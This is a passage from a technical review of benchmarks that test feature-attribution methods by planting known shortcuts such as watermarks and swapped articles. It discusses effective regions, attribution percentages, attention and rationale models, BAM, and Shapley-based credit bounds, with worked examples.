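High accuracy on new images proves that the model uses the planted change. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that other features could still "distract" a model with 95% accuracy, but they consider this a small problem because distraction can explain at most the 5% of answers that are wrong. However, this limits only the number of errors, and the bird could also affect the model's confidence without changing any of its answers.

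### Joining the effective regions

Because attribution methods score individual pixels or words, the planted change has to be local. Zhou and colleagues call the set of features that a change alters its effective region. If $q(m_l, x)$ is the input $x$ after the change $m_l$, then the region is

$$\phi_l(x) = \{i : [q(m_l, x)]_i \neq x_i\}.$$

For a watermark, this means the pixels under it. Leaving the image alone also counts as a change, with an empty region.

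It may seem natural to grade each image by the region of the change it actually received. But suppose that positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom edge. A model could classify an image as negative because there is no watermark at the top. An attribution method that highlighted the top edge would then be right, yet the benchmark would mark it wrong if it accepted only the bottom edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore grade against the joint effective region, which combines the regions of all the possible changes:

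$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x).$$

When only positive images get a watermark, the joint region in a negative image is the place where the watermark would have been.

This also limits how the designers can plant the change. If the watermark could appear anywhere, the joint region would be the whole image and every attribution method would receive a perfect score.

A later experiment on skin lesions confirms that networks use missing features as evidence. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) planted a colourful patch in every benign training image and in none of the malignant ones. The trained network correctly classified 99% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 4% of benign lesions without one, which shows that it used the absence of a patch as evidence of cancer.

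They then trained another network with a penalty for attributing "benign" predictions to the patch. This network correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% with one, so the patch still counted as strong evidence against cancer. When they extended the penalty to the "malignant" output, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%. For both networks, explaining only the "benign" predictions would have missed something the network had learned about the patch.

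The same work makes it harder to interpret a low score on an image without a watermark. Hesse and colleagues argue that standard attribution methods highlight features that are in the input, so they cannot directly show that a model relied on a feature's absence. They suggest also explaining the "malignant" output on benign images, where the patch is present and gets a negative score. Joining the regions avoids penalising a method for highlighting the place where the watermark would be, but a heatmap may be a poor way to show that the model relied on its absence.

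The joint region can also contain features that the model never uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network trained on images in which objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. High accuracy therefore justifies requiring a method to place its important scores somewhere inside the region, but not to highlight the whole region evenly.

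### The attribution percentage

Zhou and colleagues measure how well a method meets this requirement by its attribution percentage, the share of the total score that falls on a set of features $F$. If feature $i$ has score $s_i$ and the input has $D$ features, this is

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}.$$

Because the measure uses absolute values, strong evidence against the prediction counts as much as strong evidence for it. For a near-perfect model trained at $r = 0.5$, Zhou and colleagues expect a good method to put close to 100% of the score inside the joint region, whatever its size. The same measure works for features that carry no information, such as a white border added to randomly selected images. The percentage of the score on these features should fall towards zero as the model becomes more accurate.

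Random scores also put something inside the region, in proportion to its size. A watermark that covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image occupies about 2,500 of roughly 50,000 pixels, so a random map has an attribution percentage of about 5%. The table compares three maps (the second is invented, and the third uses the average for SHAP in the bird experiments):

| Region's share of the image | Attribution percentage | Compared with a random map | Average score inside, relative to outside |
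|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | the same | the same |
| 5% | 51% | 10 times | 20 times |
| 40% | 69% | 1.7 times | 3.3 times |

In the second map, pixels in the watermark score 20 times as high as the others on average, so a person would probably notice the watermark at once. The map still gets only 51%, because faint scores over the remaining 95% of the image add up to almost as much. The third map has a higher percentage, but the region stands out less in it.

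The measure therefore penalizes background noise heavily, and percentages for regions of different sizes are not directly comparable. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* reports that most methods barely reached a random baseline of 50%, but the random baseline would be 50% only if the region covered half the image.

### Artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues wanted to imitate a model that seems superhuman at a difficult visual task but actually relies on an artefact in the data. They trained a ResNet-34, a common convolutional network, on a standard collection of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most. They then collected 1,200 new photographs per species from Flickr, using 1,000 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. A network trained on the new photographs still made many errors. It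 classified 40 of 100 fish crows correctly and 37 as common ravens.

They then trained 100 networks from random starting parameters, each on a random pair of similar species and one of five changes:

- blurring
- a change in brightness
- a shift in hue
- pixel noise
- a watermark

In each case they assigned the labels at random and applied the change only to images with a positive new label. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on the test images, and only those were used to grade five attribution methods: gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

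No method consistently put close to 100% of its score inside the joint region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of its score inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, but how well it did depended heavily on the type of change. A developer looking for unknown artefacts could not tell in advance whether SHAP was likely to find them.

The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks respond to the watermark and otherwise predict the negative class by default. They also point out that methods such as LIME can easily hide a watermark, but would have to draw one to measure how much its absence matters. The heatmaps could therefore mislead someone about why the model made a negative prediction.

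If the networks work this way, some of the scores outside the region may be accurate. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it may respond to a watermark anywhere in the image, even if the watermark was in the same place in all the training examples. A negative prediction would then also depend on the absence of a watermark in the rest of the image.

The other changes raise a similar problem, because a network can recognise a blurred or brightened patch more easily by comparing it with its surroundings, even though the surroundings alone do not predict the label. *Feature salience* (2026) raises this possibility in a study of watermarked photographs of cats and dogs, where uninformative parts of an image can help a model separate the watermark from what lies beneath it. Some of the shortfall from 100% may therefore reflect what the networks really used, although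 this would hardly explain why the methods differ so much on the same network.

### Scores during training

A single percentage is hard to interpret when nobody knows exactly how much the rest of the image matters. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tracked the percentage as each network learned. With random labels, accuracy on new images can rise only if the network makes better use of the planted change. For example, a network that recognised the watermark in half the cases and guessed in the rest would be right 75% of the time. As accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, a good attribution method should assign more of its score to the joint region.

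This pattern was clearest for SHAP with watermarks. In most other combinations of method and change, the percentage rose only slightly or varied without a clear trend. The lack of a clear increase is stronger evidence against the methods than a low score at the end of training, because steady background noise in the heatmaps would lower every percentage but would not hide an increase. But the comparison isn't exact, since accuracy doesn't directly measure how much the output depends on each pixel.

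### Faint and obvious artefacts

In another 100 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested whether the artefact's visibility mattered. They trained networks in groups of five, keeping the type of change and the region the same within each group but varying the visibility, for instance by changing a watermark's font size. Ideally, the attribution percentage would stay high at every level of visibility as long as the network relied on the change.

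Zhou and colleagues thought visibility might affect the methods differently. LIME might miss a faint change because it first divides an image into patches, while the same change could produce a steeper gradient. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a consistent trend, with higher percentages for more visible watermarks. The other methods did not reliably find the faint changes either. Zhou and colleagues consider faint changes more important in practice, since people are likely to notice the obvious ones by looking at the data.

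Attribution methods also do better with more prominent features in time series. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) generated sequences of 150 random values and added a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, at a random position. The pattern was twice as strong in one class as in the other in four datasets, and twice as long in another four. They trained two types of network to distinguish the classes and tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which measures how the output changes when part of the input is hidden.

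On average, the methods located the stronger or longer pattern better than the weaker or shorter one in seven of the eight datasets. In two of those seven, the stronger or longer pattern's score was more than double the other's. The comparison of strengths is more convincing than the comparison of lengths because its two patterns covered the same number of time steps. When the patterns differed in length, a network could identify the short one from where it stopped, but the answer key did not include the steps after it. The joint effective region is meant to solve this same problem of missing evidence.

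The exception was a dataset in which the pattern was a constant upward shift and the classes differed only in the shift's length. The methods did almost no better than chance on the longer shift. Baer and colleagues suggest that the methods highlighted the points where the level changed instead of the whole interval, and note that a model may legitimately use only those points.

### Attention in beer reviews

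Zhou and colleagues applied the same approach to text, using 12,000 reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. They assigned each review a random positive or negative label, then replaced every article ("a", "an" or "the") with "the" in positive reviews and with "a" in negative ones. A short review might read "the nice beer with the hint of apple" if labeled positive and "a nice beer with a hint of apple" if labeled negative. Only the articles predict the label, and together they make up the joint effective region.

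The first model they tested was an LSTM with attention. The LSTM reads the review in both directions and produces a vector $h_i$ for each word, which combines information about the word and its context. The model then calculates weights $a_i$ that add up to 1, and bases its prediction on the weighted sum

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i.$$

If the weights showed which words mattered, almost all the weight should have been on the articles. The model was more than 97% accurate on the test reviews, but the articles received only 8.6% of the weight. They made up 7.9% of the words, so equal weights for all words would have given them nearly the same share. In individual reviews, the articles either did not stand out at all or stood out only from the words next to them.

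Zhou and colleagues then tested whether attention could distinguish useful articles from useless ones. They split each review in the middle, chose the articles in one half according to the label, and used a single randomly chosen article throughout the other half. They made two datasets, one with the predictive articles in the first half of each review and one with them in the second.

In the first run, the model trained on reviews with a predictive first half put its attention exclusively on the predictive articles. This looked like a success until Zhou and colleagues trained each model ten more times. All the models exceeded 97% accuracy, but their attention weights varied a great deal. The table gives the average share of attention over the 11 runs, with the standard deviation, and the share of words in brackets:

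| Attention on | Whole review predictive | First half predictive | Second half predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive articles | 10.3% ± 2.4 (7.9%) | 15.9% ± 25.7 (4.1%) | 12.0% ± 8.4 (3.8%) |
| Useless articles | none present | 5.9% ± 4.0 (3.8%) | 12.6% ± 9.3 (4.1%) |
| Other words | 89.7% ± 2.4 (92.1%) | 78.2% ± 24.7 (92.1%) | 75.4% ± 16.7 (92.1%) |

When the first half was predictive, the standard deviation was larger than the average. One run near 94% and ten runs near 8% would give about the same figures, so the clean result may have come from a single lucky run. When the second half was predictive, the useless articles received slightly more attention than the useful ones.

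The design of the network probably explains much of this. Because the LSTM passes information along the sentence, the vector for "beer" can record which article came before it. The model can then put its weight on "beer" and still base its prediction on the article. Models from different training runs may store this information at different positions and be equally accurate. The weights show which vectors the model combined, but not which words supplied the information in them.

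Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention is hard to use as an attribution method for understanding or debugging models. They consider the debate settled, at least for the modified reviews. Their work covers one architecture and provides little evidence about models in which each vector depends only on its own word.

### Rationale models

A rationale model avoids this particular problem. One part, the selector, chooses some of the words, and the other, the classifier, receives only those words. The selected words, called the rationale, serve as the explanation. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. One trains the selector by reinforcement learning, and the other replaces the yes-or-no choice of each word with a continuous approximation so that ordinary gradient training works.

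These models normally favour short, continuous rationales. Because the planted articles are scattered through each review, Zhou and colleagues removed the preference for continuous text. They also replaced the preference for short rationales with a penalty whenever the share of selected words in a batch of reviews differed from a target.

For methods that select words without scoring them, Zhou and colleagues report precision, the share of selected words that are predictive articles, and recall, the share of predictive articles that the method selects. An attribution percentage that measured only whether a method found all the important words would be a poor measure here, because a method could pass by selecting the entire review. The best possible precision and recall depend on how much text the model selects. When articles make up 7.9% of the words, a model that selects 7% can have perfect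 precision but a recall of at most about 89%. If it selects 15%, it can have perfect recall but a precision of at most about 53%.

When all the articles were predictive, both versions came close to these limits at almost every target between 7% and 15%. The exception was the continuous version at 7%, which tended to select the first few words of each review. Its rationales still included some articles, and all the models were more than 97% accurate. Low recall is not necessarily a fault in this test, because a single article is enough to reveal the label. Zhou and colleagues require a rationale to contain at least one article, and prefer it to contain as many as possible.

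The models did worse when only half of the articles were predictive. Their rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some were from the wrong half. The reinforcement learning version in particular missed predictive articles and selected useless ones, so its precision was well below the best possible value. Such rationales are arguably more misleading than random words, because a reader who sees "the" highlighted in both halves will probably assume that both instances affected the prediction.

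A rationale model's prediction depends only on the selected words, but not every selected word necessarily matters. The selection itself can also carry information. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a positive beer review whose entire rationale was a full stop. A full stop doesn't describe the beer, but the selector processes the whole review before selecting words. If it selects full stops in positive reviews and something else in negative ones, the classifier can learn to treat a full stop as a positive sign.

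Liu and colleagues also trained a classifier on a random 10% of the words in each review. It reached about 95% accuracy, whereas a classifier trained on complete reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. This is weaker evidence that such codes arise in practice, because the classifier did not generalise well to new reviews and may have partly memorised its training data.

Zhou and colleagues found no sign of such hidden codes in their own experiments, but their test would be a good way to detect one. If a selector read the articles and then signalled the label with punctuation, the model would have high accuracy on new reviews while its rationales contained no articles.

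### Trying a method on a known shortcut first

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method on a model that has to use a known shortcut before using the method to look for unknown ones. For the chest X-rays with timestamps, a developer would copy the dataset, assign new labels at random and stamp only the images whose new label is positive. The developer would then train a model on this copy, check its accuracy on new images and run the attribution method to see whether it highlights the stamp. The developer would use the method on the real model only if it does.

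The bird experiments suggest repeating the trial with more than one kind of artefact, including faint ones, and checking images with and without the artefact separately. SHAP might pass with a large watermark but miss a slight change in brightness. The attention results are also a reason to train the model several times, since a developer who stopped after the first run on the split reviews would have concluded that attention worked.

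## Checking what else the model depends on

High accuracy on new data can show that a model uses the planted shortcut, but other features may still influence its output. This is known as residual dependence. It may change only the model's confidence, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal it. Two early image benchmarks tested their networks on one part of the picture at a time to try to determine what the networks depended on.

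### Objects pasted on scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects out of one photo collection and pasted them at random positions onto scenes from another. Their benchmark, BAM, combines ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, with ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. It has 1,000 images for each combination.

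Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train two networks. Yang and Kim expected the object to matter much more to the network that classifies objects than to the one that classifies scenes. To check this, they removed the object from the test images, or kept the object and replaced the scene with grey. Guessing would score 10%:

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
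|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The high accuracies are the useful results. Each network does as well as before, or slightly better, without the part of the image it isn't supposed to need. The two results near 10% add little. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may fail on the altered images just because they are unlike its training images. The scene classifier also couldn't have done better with the scene greyed out, because every object appears equally often in every scene and so can't reveal the scene, however strongly it affects the network's output.

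The scene classifier became more confident on most of the images it classified correctly when the object was removed. Yang and Kim take this as evidence that the object matters less to the network than the scene pixels it covers. But the object may have been interfering with the prediction, in which case it did influence the output. A method that measures the size of an influence but not its direction could then be right to give the object a substantial score.

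Yang and Kim also varied how informative an object was. They trained ten more scene classifiers on images in which a dog appeared in one scene class, in two, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always had the dog. These are the accuracies on bamboo forests, in per cent:

| Scene classes with a dog | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the dog | 97 | 98 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 95 |
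| Without the dog | 78 | 77 | 81 | 75 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 93 |

When only bamboo forests had a dog, the dog was a perfect shortcut. Removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy by 19 percentage points, so the network was using it. But the network still recognised 78% of the bamboo forests without the dog, so it had also learned what the scene looks like. A heatmap that attributed part of the score to the bamboo would probably have been right.

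Yang and Kim conclude that the dog generally matters less as it becomes more common. The figures look more like a single step, since removing the dog causes a drop of 14 to 21 points when up to six scene classes contain it and at most 2 points when more than six do.

### Comparing scores instead of fixing the right answer

Yang and Kim did not claim to know the correct score for any part of an image. They compare a region's average score between two models or two images when they have reason to expect one score to be higher, or the two to be about equal. They use three metrics:

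- The model contrast score is the object's average score for the object classifier minus its average score for the scene classifier, on the same images. It should be large.
- The input dependence rate applies to the scene classifier. It is the share of images in which a region scores lower with the pasted object than with the original scene pixels. Scoring random regions gives about 50%.
- The input independence rate uses a patch that looks like a dog but barely changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the region's average score by less than 10%.

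To make such a patch, Yang and Kim start with the pixels of a dog and adjust them by gradient descent until the model's outputs with and without the patch are nearly the same. In one example, adding the patch changed the outputs by 0.2, while the outputs had a combined size of 31.9.

The object classifier may depend partly on the scene. A method that shows this dependence can still get a high model contrast score, as long as it gives the object much higher attribution for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. Because the score is the difference between these two attributions, a method also can't do well by giving every pixel zero attribution.

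Among the pixel-based methods, Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score, close to that of TCAV, which measures how sensitive a whole model is to a concept such as "dog" and doesn't score pixels. These two methods also tracked the dog's changing importance most closely. The attributions from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, hardly changed and always showed the dog's edges.

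Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on the input dependence rate. On the third metric, most methods gave the dog-like patch a much higher score in over 80% of the images, but these two did not. But the plain gradient had a low model contrast score, so the ranking of methods depends on the metric.

The third metric is the least convincing. A patch can leave the output unchanged because the network ignores it, or because some of its pixels raise the output and others lower it by the same amount. The search for a patch can return either kind. Yang and Kim count only positive scores, so in the second case a method that correctly reported the pixels that raised the output would appear wrong.

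Yang and Kim designed all three metrics to detect false positives, which are high scores for unimportant features. They acknowledge that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct explanations of natural images. But they argue that methods that fail this easier test will probably fail harder ones.

### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, compared each heatmap with a fixed ideal. They placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them. They concluded that it had learned the background, so an ideal heatmap would put all of its score there.

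They compared the maps from 15 methods with two answer keys. The first gives the whole background full marks and the animal none. The second weights the background by the scores it gets in a picture without an animal. They measured agreement by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The table shows five of the methods. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image, and squared SmoothGrad squares the averaged gradients:

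| Method | Whole background | Weighted background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad have the lowest scores on the first key and the highest on the second. Adebayo and colleagues say both keys support the conclusion that the methods identify the background, but that is hard to accept for these two. A method seems to score well on the second key if it highlights the background in the same way with and without an animal, which tests consistency more than correctness.

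The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and rate its readiness for sale from 1 to 5. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both, so the heatmaps did not reliably lead people to reject the faulty model.

The answer key has a more basic problem. The background predicts the label perfectly, but so does the animal. A network could have learned either or both:

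| What the network learned | Background alone | Animal alone | Complete image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| Animal only | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Both | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

The 97% result shows that the network learned the background, but not whether it also learned the animal. To test this, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on animals alone, on backgrounds alone and on the two combined. An answer key that counts every attribution score on the animal as an error is therefore wrong for this model.

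Even separating the animal from the background is difficult, because cutting a dog out of a picture leaves a dog-shaped hole. Zhou and colleagues note that if a map highlights the background exactly up to the dog's edge, the network may be responding to the outline. Such a map would match the answer key closely, even though it would be evidence that the dog matters.

Text benchmarks face the same problem. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) warn that a model may not learn a planted rule if the original data contain a simpler or more useful one. They recommend testing the model on the original data, where relying on the planted rule should lower its accuracy.

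In their example, they removed every negative sentence containing "movie" from a set of film reviews. The word occurred in fewer than 3.3% of the sentences, but a model trained on the remaining data was only 47.5% accurate on test sentences that contained it. This is good evidence that the model learned the rule, but it doesn't show that the other words no longer affected its predictions.

### A faithful map with a score of 62%

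A small invented model shows how perfect accuracy and residual dependence can coexist. Each text contains a shortcut token and ten ordinary words. The shortcut adds 8 to the logit or subtracts 8 from it. Each ordinary word adds or subtracts 0.5:

$$z = 8s + 0.5\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i, \qquad s, w_i \in \{-1, +1\}.$$

The model predicts "positive" if $z$ is above zero. The ten words can contribute 5 at most, so they can never outweigh the shortcut. If the shortcut determines the labels, the model is 100% accurate. But the words still affect its confidence, as these figures for a positive shortcut show:

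| Positive words | Negative words | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 99.9998% |
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 95.3% |

This model is simple enough that the contributions are undisputed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline both give the shortcut a score of 8 and each word 0.5, in absolute value. The total is 13, so the shortcut's attribution percentage is 8/13, or about 62%.

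| Attribution method | Shortcut | Each word | Attribution percentage | Precision at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 8 | 0.5 | 62% | 1 |
| Leaves out the words | 8 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

A benchmark that treats 100% as the correct result would give a better score to the method that leaves out a real influence. Precision at 1 doesn't have this problem, because both methods give the shortcut the highest score, but for the same reason it doesn't show which one is faithful.

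The shortcut's share can be much lower in longer texts. With 40 words that each add or subtract 0.5 at random, the model would still be about 99.4% accurate, because most of the words' effects cancel out. The shortcut's share would be 8/28, or 29%. Zhou and colleagues' 95% accuracy threshold therefore doesn't limit how much of a faithful map belongs to other features.

The training data affect how much a model is likely to depend on ordinary words when a shortcut is present. The models that Bastings and colleagues trained still need those words to classify the unaltered texts, so training should do little to reduce the words' influence when a shortcut appears. A model trained on completely random labels doesn't need ordinary words, so training should reduce their influence. But this effect is weak once the shortcut dominates. In the example with ten words, the training loss for a positive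 text is 0.0003 when the words cancel out and only 0.05 when all of them are negative.

Whether the words count as unimportant depends on the definition. *Null importance* (2026) separates functional, conditional and risk-based definitions, and uses synthetic data, including highly correlated pairs of features, to show that they can classify the same feature differently. Roughly, a feature matters in the functional sense if changing it changes the output, and in the risk-based sense if the model makes more errors without it. The ten words matter in the functional sense but not in the risk-based sense.

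### How much credit the planted feature should get

When the original features still predict the label to some extent, even the designers may not expect the planted feature to get 100% of the score. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to work out a minimum. They treat the features in the joint effective region as one player, $M$, and all the others as a second player, $O$. If $a(F)$ is the model's accuracy when only the features $F$ are available, the two Shapley values are

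$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big],$$

$$v(O) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(O) - a(\varnothing) + a(M \cup O) - a(M)\big].$$

Each value is the average gain in accuracy when that player joins first and when it joins second.

Blacking out the missing features would create images unfamiliar to the model, so $a(F)$ is instead defined by drawing two images at random that are identical in $F$ and comparing the model's prediction for one with the label of the other. If $F$ contains no information about the label, the prediction and label match no more often than they would by chance.

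Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that a watermark always matches the label, and that the model has accuracy $p$. The four accuracies are then as follows:

- $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$, because the model has no information.
- $a(M \cup O) = p$, because the model has the whole image.
- $a(M) = p$, because all images with the same watermark features have the same label, so exchanging one for another doesn't change the number of correct answers.
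- $a(O) \leq r$ for $r$ of at least 0.5, which is the limit that label reassignment sets.

Substituting these values gives

$$v(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p - 0.5 - a(O)\big], \qquad v(O) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(O) - 0.5\big].$$

Together they add up to $p - 0.5$. Dividing $v(M)$ by this total gives the planted feature's share of the credit:

$$\bar{v}(M) = \frac{2p - 0.5 - a(O)}{2p - 1} \geq \frac{2p - 0.5 - r}{2p - 1}.$$

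For a perfect classifier, $p = 1$ and the minimum is $1.5 - r$:

| Probability of keeping the label, $r$ | Minimum share for the planted feature | Maximum share for the original features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 70% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |

At $r = 0.5$, the original features can't improve accuracy, so the planted feature gets all the credit for the model's accuracy. At $r = 1$, no label has changed, and the bird and the watermark each predict the label perfectly.

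Zhou and colleagues compared real attribution percentages with this minimum in 120 training runs. They used five types of image change, six values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1, and four pairs of bird species for each combination. The species looked alike in two of the pairs and were easy to tell apart in the other two. Every model exceeded 95% accuracy.

With SHAP, the watermark's share clearly fell as $r$ rose. The gradient method also followed the predicted range, but only on images that had a watermark. The other types of change did not show this trend, even with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The similarity of the species also made no clear difference, although easily distinguished birds should have been more useful to the network.

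Zhou and colleagues are concerned that many heatmaps conflict with a widely accepted definition of credit. However, the minimum concerns accuracy across a dataset, while a heatmap explains the output for one image, and the two can differ considerably. In the model with ten words, for example, if the words don't predict the labels, the shortcut deserves 100% of the credit for the model's accuracy but supplies only 62% of the total contribution to a single logit.

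The calculation also can't distinguish between perfect classifiers, because it uses only their predictions on the dataset, which are the same as the labels. At $r = 1$, one network might ignore the watermark and another might ignore the bird, yet both would have the same 50% split. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their definition counter-intuitively makes the accuracy with the planted feature alone equal to the accuracy with the whole image, and they leave open whether that is reasonable. So a percentage below $1.5 - r$ is a reason to look more closely at a method, but doesn't prove that its map is wrong.

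### When the network learned something else

Equally accurate models can use different features. *AttributionLab* shows this with a dataset of two images. One contains a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other contains a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network relied only on the objects at the edge.

To find out which objects the trained network used, the researchers tested it on the edge objects and the central objects separately. It still got both answers right when given only the edge objects, but got only one right when given only the central ones. They concluded that it had not used the central objects at all.

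Two training images are enough to show that this can happen, but not how often. The word "completely" is also a little too strong. A network that gives the same answer to both images would get one of them right, as this one did, but the central objects might still have changed its confidence.

In such cases, a poor benchmark score could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model learned something unexpected. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this ambiguity the "blame problem" in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. One of the paper's examples is a synthetic dataset whose points form clusters. The answer key lists the horizontal feature as irrelevant for one cluster, but the trained network uses that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbour. A method that gives the feature a high score would be marked wrong even though it is right about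 the network.

The choice of metric can also change the result. The two answer keys for the bird and dog images illustrate this better than Akhavan Rahnama's numerical example, which is meant to show different similarity measures ranking different explanations first. Recalculating its figures shows that all three measures rank the same explanation first.

Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test methods on models simple enough for people to read the correct scores from them, but concedes that methods that succeed there may not succeed on complex networks. *ShapBPT* (2026) warns that a network may classify an object from partial details or weak correlations, so it repeats an experiment with a simple formula in place of the network. The formula outputs the share of the object's pixels that are visible, so the correct scores are known with certainty.

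Other recent work still relies on accuracy to infer what a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, the 2026 benchmark with geometric shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes, gives all six classes the same distribution of backgrounds and uses different backgrounds for training and testing. Its networks reach about 99% test accuracy. The researchers conclude that the shape drives the classification and that they can reasonably assume the networks' decisions match the answer key.

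The first conclusion is well founded. Unlike the bamboo forest, these backgrounds don't predict the label, so a network can't reach 99% without using the shape. But it may need only part of the shape, such as the corners of a square. The benchmark scores a map by its cosine similarity to a mask of the whole shape. If a network used only a quarter of the shape's pixels, a map that evenly highlighted exactly those pixels would score $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, while one that evenly highlighted the whole shape would score 1.

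Some of the shapes are filled and others are empty. To recognise an empty circle, a network may need to use the background visible inside it, so pixels outside the drawn figure can also be relevant. The researchers use the same scores to decide which other metrics for attribution methods are reliable, so an error in the answer key could affect those conclusions too.

### Contradictory labels and rankings

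One way to reduce the ambiguity is to make the shortcut contradict the original label, as Bastings and colleagues did in one version of their test. High accuracy then shows that the shortcut outweighs the other words.

Contradictory labels confirm which part of the input decides the answer, but they don't measure how much the rest contributes. In the model with ten words, a positive shortcut still decides the answer when every word is negative, but the logit falls from 13 to 3, so the words do have an effect.

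Ranking metrics such as precision at $k$ and mean rank require the shortcut tokens to come first, but not to receive all of the attribution. A method can assign weak contributions to many other words without being penalized. This fits the claim Bastings and colleagues make for their checks, that the shortcut tokens must be the most important ones.

With two shortcut tokens, however, even this claim may be too strong. Suppose each token adds 4 to the logit and the word "terrible" subtracts 5. The total is 3, so the model correctly predicts "positive". But if a method ignores signs, a faithful ranking puts "terrible" first and one shortcut token third, so precision at 2 is 0.5. High accuracy shows that the tokens together outweigh the other words, but not that each token matters more than every other word.

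A ranking with signs avoids the error in this example, because "terrible" opposes the prediction and goes to the bottom. But it wouldn't help if another word supported the prediction more strongly than one of the shortcut tokens did. This could easily happen in the standard version of the test, where the shortcut and the review often indicate the same label.

### Changing each part of the input

Designers can measure how much each part matters by changing one part at a time and recording the change in the logit. In the model with ten words, if the shortcut and all the words in a text are positive, reversing the shortcut lowers the logit from 13 to −3, a change of 16. Reversing one word instead lowers it by 1, so the ten separate changes add up to 10. The shortcut accounts for 16 of the total 26, again 62%. The benchmark could then grade methods against this figure instead of 100%.

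Designers have to change the words one at a time. If five words are positive and five are negative, reversing all ten at once leaves the logit unchanged, because their effects cancel out both before and after the reversal. The words would seem irrelevant, even though a faithful map would give them 38% of the total score.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also measures how much a model depends on a shortcut. Its synthetic inputs combine two underlying values, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature the model is meant to use. The researchers vary both values and record the model's decision for each combination. They calculate the model's reliance on the shortcut as the difference between how closely these decisions follow a rule based only on the shortcut and how closely they follow a rule based only on the core feature. They then subtract the reliance of an optimal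 classifier, because a classifier should make some use of any feature that helps predict the label. In one example, the remaining bias is 0.53.

This approach is harder to apply to the birds and dogs. If a network can recognise either the animal or the background, removing just one may make little difference because the other is enough, so both can look unimportant. Showing the network a bird in front of bamboo would test which clue is stronger, but the training data contain no such images, so its response might be arbitrary.

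BAM and label reassignment avoid this difficulty because their training data include the necessary combinations. In BAM, designers can replace a dog with a backpack and keep the bedroom. At $r = 0.5$, watermarks are equally common on both species of bird, so designers can add a watermark to a photograph or put the same watermark on a different bird without creating an unfamiliar kind of image. If the network's output changed with the bird while the watermark stayed the same, this would reveal a remaining dependence on the bird that was not visible in the accuracy figures. In *Feature salience*, by contrast, the watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a network can classify more accurately by using the animals as well. The study compares networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks.

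## Running control models that have no reason to use the shortcut

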